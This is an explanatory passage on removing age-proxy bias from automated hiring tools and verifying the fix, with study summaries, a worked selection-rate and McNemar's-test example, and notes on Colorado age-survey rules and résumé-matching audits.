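Pope and Sydnor tried their method on data from a US programme that predicts which unemployed people will need help finding work. They report that, compared with banning the disputed variables, it can eliminate proxy effects while maintaining accuracy. That makes it a better choice than a ban, but doesn't show that it is as accurate as leaving the model unchanged.

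Anzenberg and colleagues argue that employers need not choose between accuracy and fairness. The hiring model Match Score had an 85% chance of ranking a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, compared with 77% for the best general language models, and its lowest racial impact ratio was 0.957. But "successful" in their data meant getting an interview, an offer or a job, so the study measured how well the models agreed with recruiters. It also compared different models rather than one model before and after a correction, and the researchers' employer sells Match Score.

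Correcting for an age proxy can make a tool worse at identifying qualified applicants when the proxy contains job-related information that the tool can't get elsewhere. At the software company whose recent graduates knew a newer language, ignoring graduation year would let through more people who don't know it. The company could test applicants on the language instead, but it would have to pay for the test, and applicants would have to spend time taking it.

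### Checking that the remedy worked

Before switching to the corrected tool, the employer can run last year's applications through both versions. The original tool advanced 88 of the 400 older applicants in that pool. Suppose the new version advances 30 older applicants whom the original rejected, and rejects 10 whom it advanced. The older group's selection rate rises from 22% to 27%. McNemar's test gives 19²/40, or about 9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance.

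If recruiters still have time for only 268 people, 20 fewer younger applicants will advance. Their selection rate falls from 30% to 26.7%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.73 to 1.01. The employer should look at who those 20 people are, in case the new version has reduced the age gap by passing over more women or Black applicants.

Comparing this year's applicants with last year's is a much weaker test. Detecting a rise in the older group's rate from 22% to 27% with 80% probability takes about 1,150 older applicants in each year. The mix of jobs and applicants may also have changed, so the employer should compare the gap between age groups within each posting as well as the older group's rate.

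Both comparisons require applicants' ages. In Colorado, an age survey should be voluntary, because the state bans asking for age on an initial application, and its guidance counts everything an applicant must submit as part of that application, including a second required form.

Tests with matched résumés are the easiest to repeat because they don't require real ages. Castleman and colleagues' method of adding and removing qualifications works with an employer's own job postings, and using new postings makes it less likely that the model was trained on the test material. A tool that keeps learning from recruiters' decisions needs especially frequent testing, because the next batch of decisions can reintroduce a penalty the developer has removed.

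The employer should also track what happens to the extra older applicants after screening. In the earlier example, recruiters hired 22 of the 88 older people the tool advanced. If the tool now advances 108 and recruiters still hire 22, older applicants are no more likely to get a job than before.
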